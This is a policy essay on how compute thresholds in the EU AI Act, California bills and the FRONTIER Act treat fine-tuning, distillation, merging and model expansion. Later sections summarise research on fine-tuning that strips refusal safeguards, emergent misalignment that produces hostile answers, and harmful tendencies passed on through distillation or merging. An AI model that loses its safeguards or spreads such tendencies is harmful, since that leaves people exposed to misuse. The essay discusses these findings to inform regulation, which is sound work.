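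The first American threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report certain models, but not to get approval for them. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. "Trained" could mean all the training the weights had ever gone through, or only the run that produced the latest version, so the developer of Model A could have argued that it didn't have to report.

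The vetoed California bill SB 1047 mentioned fine-tuning, but apparently only for models that had already crossed 10^26 FLOP. Under that wording, a developer could have started well below the threshold and kept adding compute, and the bill would not have covered the model however large the total became.

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act closes the gap by applying its threshold to the *cumulative* compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, explains that the total includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Read literally, that phrase would end the count at release, even if the developer keeps training the model. The European Commission takes a broader view and tells developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life, including after it goes on the market.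 Its guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, both include compute from subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. SB 53 also includes "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, while the FRONTIER Act's wording is "other substantial modification."

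The change of adjective raises a small doubt about whether the total includes continued training of a model that is still below the threshold. Elsewhere, the House bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a *frontier* model is deployed, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature. Those changes need little or no training compute. Continued training of a model below the threshold doesn't fit this definition, and it isn't on the bill's list either, so a developer could argue that it doesn't count. A court would probably disagree, because the total would then include a small fine-tune but leave out a huge second round of pretraining. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "continued training" to the list.

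| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Later training by the same developer | Who may change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Not mentioned | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Included through "cumulative"; the preamble names fine-tuning | European Commission, in either direction |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | State legislature |
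| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification | Commerce Department official, upwards only |

The last column may matter more than the wording as the technology changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years but could only increase it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and aim for a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If dangerous models began to appear at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them without a new act of Congress.

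### The European lifecycle rule

Counting compute across versions doesn't settle whether they are one model or several. The European Commission acknowledges that this boundary is hard to draw when developers distil, compress and merge their models, so it defines "model" broadly. Under this definition, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle rather than a new model. Different rules apply if someone else modifies the model.

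Under the European approach, all the versions in the January-to-September example therefore count as one model, because they descend from the pretraining run that began in January. The developer doesn't have to start again with each version, but it must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at intervals and before "key decisions".

The rule is sensible for ongoing duties. A developer can't escape them by claiming that an update is really the old model, because the duties already applied to the old model. It also doesn't have to file new paperwork for every bug fix. Under an approval law, however, the rule would leave no event to trigger a new approval. If one lifecycle needed one approval, a permission granted in January would cover whatever the model had become by September. The definition also seems to cover a second large round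 of training on the same weights, even if that round used several times the compute of the first.

The AI Office's April 2025 draft was quite different. It treated a developer's own modification as a "distinct model" if the modification used more than a third of the compute that brought a model under the relevant duties. That came to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties on documentation and about 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. Another large pretraining run also counted as a distinct model, while anything smaller was a "version". According to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines apply a compute threshold for creating new models only to outsiders who modify someone else's model.

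The draft would have given an approval law a recurring trigger, but a very frequent one. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier performs 3 × 10^21 operations in 75 seconds and 3 × 10^24 in about 21 hours. A developer training continuously on it could have produced a new model for documentation purposes every 75 seconds and one for systemic-risk purposes nearly every day. The AI Office warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change.

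### After a line of models crosses the threshold

A cumulative compute total can only go up, so once a line of models has crossed the threshold, every later checkpoint in that line is above it too, whether the developer has added a dangerous skill or made a minor fix. The total still identifies which models fall under the law, but it can no longer identify which changes to them should need approval. The crossing happens only once, and usually between two checkpoints that behave almost identically.

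The model in the table would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the way through its first run of 30 trillion. It would remain above the threshold through the rest of pretraining, both releases and any later development.

Earlier checkpoints cause the opposite problem. The pretrained checkpoint in the table stays at 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP however much its descendants are trained. A developer that later found a much better way to train it could add almost 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and remain below the American threshold. The new version might outperform an older model that had needed approval.

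A legislature could make the total useful again by requiring a new approval each time it doubles. A line approved at 10^26 FLOP would then need approval again at 2 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26, which the developer could plan for. Approval at each doubling would make more sense than approval at fixed steps, because the same amount of compute matters less as a line grows. Under the scaling law above, adding 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that has already used 2 × 10^25 cuts the prediction error by about 10%, but adding it to a model at 2 × 10^26 cuts the error by only 1.4%.

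But a doubling of compute is still a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. The scaling law describes text prediction during pretraining, and a short round of reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things it previously did badly. A developer could make that change just after an approval and still be far from the doubling that requires another. Doublings would work as a backstop for very large training efforts, but changes that need little compute would need some other trigger.

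### How good a filter compute is

These difficulties matter less when compute is used only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argued that it shouldn't determine by itself which safeguards a developer needs. Its main advantages are that a company can measure it early, outsiders can check it, and most developers can see at once that they are far below the threshold. Tests for dangerous capabilities may measure risk better, but somebody has to decide which of the many models to test.

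The European system works roughly this way, because a developer above the threshold can contest its model's classification. The European Commission considers test results and forecasts but gives no credit for safeguards, because it treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as the field advances. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again. For a model that keeps changing, this duty is closer to a defined trigger for review than anything in the compute total.

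Sara Hooker criticizes the use of compute as a filter in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she observes that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training FLOP. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos also quote, worries that a threshold encourages companies to keep their models under it, which doesn't necessarily make the models safer.

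Hooker's objection is strong if the law relies on compute alone. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a sparse model that matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. V3 uses 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. The European threshold lies between the two, so it catches Llama 3.1 and misses V3, even though V3 warrants at least as much concern if judged by ability.

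An earlier 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also covered models that used less compute, if a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The final version dropped this provision. The provision would have kept the threshold current as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to predict test results before training, losing much of the certainty that made compute attractive as a measure.

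More efficient models fall below a fixed threshold, but growing budgets bring other models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed what share would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When they published in April 2025, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two had exceeded 10^26.

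| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The exact numbers depend on guesses about spending, and the database behind them covers only notable models. The forecast also leaves out models that companies never release, which would matter greatly if approval applied to training or internal use. The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, and more new models should cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before. An authority that hired enough staff to review two models could soon have dozens to review.

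artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reported an estimate that 11 developers worldwide had models above the European threshold in April 2025. With about 30 models counted in the same month, that is nearly three per developer, not counting versions. An authority's workload therefore depends heavily on whether it approves developers, lines of models or individual releases.

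France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10^25 but requires the Commission to amend it when algorithmic or hardware improvements make that necessary. Cheaper hardware makes large runs more common, which favours a higher threshold, while better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which favours a lower one.

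Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep an authority's workload fairly steady. But a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. And a model that needed approval in March could stop needing it in June because another company had trained a much larger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

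## Fine-tuning and the share of compute that makes a new model

Compute totals are easiest to apply when one developer does all the training and keeps the records. But other people often do the fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, sometimes for a few hundred dollars, and lawmakers have to decide whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the same way as pretraining, but with far fewer examples, chosen for a purpose such as teaching the model to read contracts. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They also cite two studies of the inner workings of fine-tuned models, from 2023 and 2024, which both found that fine-tuning mostly builds on abilities the model already has.

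A law that required approval for every fine-tuned model would therefore cover a huge number of harmless ones. In December 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. A staff of 100 officials, each reviewing one model a week, would need more than 15 years to review the Llama versions alone.

### The European one-third rule

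The EU AI Act allows that fine-tuning may create a new model, but it doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the legally responsible "provider" of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

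The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute. The draft had applied its fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to outsiders too, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Someone fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would have reached that threshold after 1.25 billion tokens, but would reach the final rule's threshold only after 10 trillion.

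Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the amount for its Qwen models (Curl, 2025, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*). If a modifier can't be expected to know the amount and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

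| Original model | One third of its compute (FLOP) | Fallback if its compute is unknown (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback is stricter in every row, by a factor of about 50 in the first and seven in the last. If the original developer keeps the training compute secret, others who modify the model can therefore come under the rule much sooner. A modifier who knows the model's size and the number of training tokens can avoid this by estimating the compute with the standard formula.

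The rule applies only to outsiders, since the Commission treats the original developer's changes as part of the same model's lifecycle. Who counts as the modifier is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through an interface without holding the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification. It must document what it changed, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then takes on the Act's systemic-risk duties, which include reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not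 reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

A modifier doesn't need permission for any of this, but it faces penalties if it ignores its duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule in 2026. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the version of 18 July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still gives the one-third figure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, and mentions no change to the rule.

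Few modifiers are likely to reach the one-third threshold for now. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional cases, although the Commission's guidelines say it expects more such cases as companies use more compute for modifications. Some modifiers could also stay below the threshold by modifying a model in stages. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications count together toward the threshold, and it advises companies to keep track of them.

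Even if each company keeps a running total, the rule could miss a series of changes by different companies. Suppose four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive. The final model has used almost three times as much compute as the original, but if the rule compares each change only with the model that company received, none of the four becomes a provider.

### Where the 15% rule comes from

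Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure for a different purpose. They wanted American law to count fine-tuning towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold only when it exceeded 15% of the model's original training compute, in one run or across several. This would separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining."

To find the dividing line, they looked for the smallest general improvement that a test could reliably detect. They used data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study by DeepMind of how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. They estimated that a model's test loss, its average error in predicting text it has not seen, varies by about 1% (one standard deviation) through chance. A fall of 2% is therefore probably a real improvement. Under the scaling law they use, with its exponent of −0.15, the compute needed for that fall is:

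(new compute ÷ old compute)^−0.15 = 0.98

new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer needs 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15% to avoid false positives. Under the same formula, a modification at the European limit of one third lowers loss by 4.2%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula leaves out the floor on loss. In the Chinchilla paper, loss falls towards about 1.69 rather than zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent of about 0.15 describes only the part of the loss above that floor. For the Chinchilla model, the paper's formula gives a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Cutting the total loss by 2% means removing about 0.039, or 16% of the part above the floor, which takes roughly three times the original compute.

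Fine-tuning would probably need even more compute. The 0.15 exponent assumes that the developer enlarges the model and the dataset together, but fine-tuning only adds data. So 15% looks much too low as a test of whether a model has become detectably better at predicting text in general.

It may still be too high as a test of danger, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one specialised subject makes up a thousandth of the test material and is about as hard to predict as the rest. Halving the model's loss on that subject would reduce its overall loss by only 0.05%, a fortieth of the improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos set out to detect. If the subject were pathogen design, an authority would care a great deal about that change.

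Pistillo and Villalobos's worked example contains a separate mistake. They suggest that under a 15% rule, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15% to such a model brings it to only about 1.7 × 10^25. It would need another 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times its original compute, to reach the threshold. For a 15% increase to be enough, a model must start at about 8.7 × 10^25. The mistake matters because they used 1.5 × 10^25 to estimate that an authority would have to watch fewer than ten developers.

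The rule also has an awkward cutoff for fine-tuning. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 14% has used about 1.08 × 10^26 in all, but the fine-tuning doesn't count under the rule, so the model stays below the threshold. If the fine-tuning run were slightly longer, all of its compute would count toward the total.

### SB 1047's fixed amount

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a "covered model" would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The starting model would normally have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million.

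For a starting model just above 10^26 FLOP, the fixed amount was about 30% of the original compute, close to the European fraction. For a model ten times larger, it would have been 3%. A fixed amount therefore gets stricter relative to the model as models grow, but it is easier to apply because developers who modify a model need to know only how much compute they used and whether the law covers the starting model.

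| Rule | Threshold for modifying a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | The fine-tuning counts towards the model's total |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million | The modifier becomes the developer of a new covered model |

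### What small amounts of training can do

Researchers have produced large changes with far less training than would trigger any of these rules. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge one exception, a method called UL2R, in which the developer briefly trains a finished language model on a mixture of exercises, such as filling in missing passages and predicting the next word. They quote an assessment that this can "drastically improve performance" with only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

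Google researchers tested UL2R on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Tay, Wei, Chung and colleagues (2022) reported in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* that the method could match the finished PaLM with about half its compute. An outsider who made the same improvement with 0.1% extra compute would have stayed far below both the 15% and one-third thresholds.

In a more recent example, DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained R1-Zero from the base version of V3 by reinforcement learning, using problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming whose answers could be checked automatically. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took about 101,000 chip-hours by DeepSeek's account, roughly 4% of what it had used to pretrain V3. The base weights are public, so a well-funded outsider could have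 done the same without becoming a provider under the one-third criterion.

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability was new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This supports the view that such training mostly brings out abilities already present.

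That finding is a better reason to test the original model thoroughly than to ignore later training. The original model may already be dangerous if a criminal can cheaply check whether an attempt has worked, but a model that succeeds the first time is much more helpful when every failed attempt is expensive or attracts attention.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. If each example were 500 tokens long, the same fine-tuning on the 400-billion-parameter model would take about a ten-millionth of its pretraining compute.

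Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in a similar way. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and further training can make them refuse less often, sometimes by accident. The model has no more knowledge or skill than before, but it now helps with requests it used to refuse. A test of ability alone could therefore show no change in a model that had become much easier to misuse.

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because a limit of 0.1% would catch much ordinary fine-tuning and still miss a run of a few thousand examples. An authority can use compute to identify large-scale retraining, where the modifier has effectively become a developer. For smaller changes, the training data and its effect on behaviour matter instead, and an authority can learn about that effect only by testing the model.

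### Who is responsible for smaller changes

The European guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification that uses less than a third of the original compute. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done.

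Orrick therefore advises providers to put the missing duties into their contracts. A licence could require customers to report modifications, allow audits and pay any fines that their changes cause. This can work for a company with a few hundred business customers, but it is much less useful for open weights, which anyone can download and modify anonymously. Strict licence terms can also disqualify a developer from the Act's exemptions for open-source models, although the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions.

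California's current law, SB 53, leaves a similar gap. It requires developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must do this when an unrelated person modified the model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

SB 1047 required the original developer to assess the risks of modified versions before releasing a model. The bill called most modified versions below its fine-tuning threshold "covered model derivatives", a category that also included unmodified copies and models combined with other software. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol that included tests for whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk and explained how those tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer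 could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The drafting was imperfect because a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap runs that most people can afford. Critics could also object that the original developer would be held responsible for what strangers did.

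Still, testing a model this way before release suits an approval law better than pursuing people who modify it afterward. Before approving the release of the weights, an authority could fine-tune a copy of the model or require the developer to do so. The tests would show whether a cheap modification removes the safeguards and how capable the model is without them. They could not cover every later technique, but they would address a foreseeable danger while the authority can still prevent the release.

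### The small company and the large open model

American lawmakers have not clearly settled whether a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a frontier developer. Suppose a company with five employees downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It uses another 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth as much, to train the model to answer tax questions, and offers it to accountants.

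The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model." A frontier model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." On one reading, the tax company has trained a new model whose total compute includes the original run, which makes the company a frontier developer.

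The company could reply that it used only 10^20 FLOP, and that the definition combines only the training done by a single developer. "The developer" would then mean whoever did both the original run and the fine-tuning. The wording allows either reading. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model, and it mentions no exemption for downstream modifiers.

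If the first reading is right, the company would fall in the bill's lowest tier, which has no minimum revenue. It would have to produce a deployment report and give notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a violation could cost it up to $1 million a day. The report might be short, covering matters such as the model's languages, intended use and restrictions. It must also include any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, but the bill requires only large developers to have a framework.

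The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set criteria for "substantial modification", and could exclude ordinary fine-tuning. But the reporting duty also covers "new" models, and the criteria wouldn't determine whether the tax company is a frontier developer.

SB 53's definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, is almost the same, and Curl thinks it does include the original developer's compute. Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might then technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service. But if the original compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build products close to the frontier on open models and avoid the law. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

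The House bill does something similar for its heavier duties, which apply only to companies that have spent a lot on AI development, but it has no such condition for the lowest tier. As long as that tier requires only reports, an overly broad definition is mostly a nuisance. If Congress used the same definition in an approval law, the tax company might have to wait months for permission to release its product. Congress could prevent this by requiring approval for a modified model only when the company's own training exceeds a minimum share of the original compute. The tax company would then be exempt, while a company that retrained an open model on a large scale would still need approval.

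## Distillation, merging and model expansion

A company can build a strong model with little training of its own by reusing training that someone has already done. It can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), combine the weights of several models (merging), or enlarge a trained model and continue training it (expansion). Exempting companies that do little training of their own could therefore exempt some strong models.

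### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". A developer that can run the teacher itself can copy the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Asked to continue "The capital of France is", the teacher might give "Paris" 97% and spread the rest over other words. Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p_T, and the student's, p_S:

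L = Σ p_T(w) × log [p_T(w) ÷ p_S(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and L is zero when the two models agree exactly.

An outsider who reaches the teacher through an API usually gets text without the full list of probabilities. It can still collect the answers and fine-tune the student to predict them one token at a time, as with any other text:

L = −Σ log p_S(next token of the answer | question and earlier tokens)

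Pistillo and Villalobos collected older measurements of how much compute distillation saves. In a 2023 study called MiniLLM, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the language model BERT, and Microsoft's Orca took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its teachers. They conclude from such figures that a developer may need up to ten times less compute for a model at least as capable as its teacher.

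That goes further than the evidence. A student can be ten times smaller because it performs somewhat worse, and Orca still trailed GPT-4, its other teacher. The MiniLLM figure compares models at equal performance, but a 60% saving is only a factor of 2.5. The tenfold savings at equal performance come from related methods for training agents by reinforcement learning. In one, "kickstarting", students guided by trained agents caught up with an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and eventually did 42% better. The same factor may not hold for language models.

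The compute saved by distillation also depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher first. Busbridge, Shidani, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many teachers and students of different sizes. They found that distillation can beat ordinary pretraining when a teacher already exists or will teach several students. A developer that must first train a teacher, and wants only one student, generally does better to train the student directly. So distillation mostly shifts compute from the student's total to the teacher's, which is awkward for a law that counts each model's compute separately.

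### Distilled reasoning models

When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with a long course of reinforcement learning instead of a teacher, and that version solved only 47.0%.

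A thousand examples can be enough to change a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and used about three millionths of the compute behind the base model. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the competition's 30 problems, up from 8. Thirty problems is a small test, but the DeepSeek result is consistent with this one.

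Some of the gain from distillation may only bring out skills that the base model already had. Yue and colleagues concluded that this is mostly what reinforcement learning does, but they found that distillation can do more. The distilled model solved problems that its base model did not, even when both had a great many attempts.

### Merging weights

Merging needs no training data and no training run. In its simplest form, someone takes two models with the same architecture and averages each weight:

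W = (W_A + W_B) ÷ 2

Another method starts from the common ancestor, W_0, and adds the changes that each fine-tune made to it, scaled by a chosen number λ:

W = W_0 + λ[(W_A − W_0) + (W_B − W_0)]

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after fine-tuning on code and 0.47 after fine-tuning on Japanese. Averaging the two fine-tuned weights gives 0.515, and adding both changes to the base weight with λ = 1 gives 0.53. A laptop can do this arithmetic for a small model in minutes. Merging works best on models with a shared ancestor, because separately pretrained models store similar skills in different weights.

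A merged model can do things that none of the original models does well. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing, Tang and colleagues (2025) merged a Japanese model with two that were good at mathematics. The merged model scored 52.0% on school mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 9.6% for the Japanese model and 30.0% for the better of the two mathematics models. The researchers used a program to try many merging recipes and keep the best, which took compute for running models rather than training them.

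Developers also merge checkpoints from a single training run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma, Yan and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports that averaging recent checkpoints of a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active at a time, raised its score on a programming test from 54.3 to 61.6. A developer could therefore average ten checkpoints that an authority had already examined and produce an eleventh that is better than any of them, without further training.

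Merging can combine well with distillation. In *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, Wu, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged a distilled reasoning model with a model that answers quickly. Answers became up to 55% shorter with no loss of accuracy, so the same ability takes less compute to use. However, Hammoud, Michieli, Pizzati and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that common merging methods can pass one parent's poor safety behaviour to the merged model.

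### Enlarging a trained model

Expansion starts a large model from the weights of a smaller one instead of from random numbers. One way is to copy layers, as the Korean company Upstage did in 2023 to build SOLAR. It made two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers of one copy and the first eight of the other, and stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. Upstage then had to train the combined model further because it at first did worse than the original.

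Another way is to copy the units within a layer, often called neurons. If a neuron produces the value h and passes it on with weight w, the developer can replace it with two identical neurons that each pass it on with half the weight:

w × h = (w ÷ 2) × h + (w ÷ 2) × h

The larger model starts out giving exactly the same answers, and has room to learn more. Its cumulative compute is the sum of two training runs:

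C ≈ 6 × P_small × D_small + 6 × P_large × D_large

where P is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76% compared with training the large model from scratch. The 76% figure comes from an image classifier. In the same study, the method saved 39% on the language model BERT-Base and 60% on a small GPT model. Another method saved 45% on BERT-Base but only 23% on a version of GPT-2. These models are tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters at most. Du, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their expanded model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 300 billion, a saving of about 35%.

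Even the smallest of these savings could matter legally. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch would take 9.6 × 10^25 with a 20% saving. That would put it below the American threshold, even with the smaller model's training included in the total.

### How the triggers respond

Distillation causes the largest gap between compute and ability, as in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model. Its Qwen base model has 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the student took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, if the 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice. The teacher, R1, took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it to pretrain V3.

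| What the law counts | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the American 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last training run | 1.6 × 10^21 | No | No |
| All training of the student's weights | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| That, plus generating the examples | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The student's total, multiplied by ten | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The student's total plus the teacher's | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
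| Only the teacher's total | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |

The preamble to the EU AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but this adds almost nothing to a distilled model's total. DeepSeek reported using about 5,000 chip-hours to create its examples, roughly one five-hundredth of what pretraining V3 took. Most of the compute in distillation goes into training the teacher, which the European Commission lets developers leave out. The synthetic data rule matters more for reinforcement learning.

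Merging adds no training compute, so an approval trigger based on new training would never apply to it. A capability test would detect the improved Japanese mathematics score as easily as the same improvement from training. It would also detect the capabilities of DeepSeek's student model, regardless of total compute. But the compute records would give no one a reason to run the test.

Test results also don't show where a model came from, which can matter separately. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. An evaluator who knew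 the teacher's faults would therefore know what to look for in the student.

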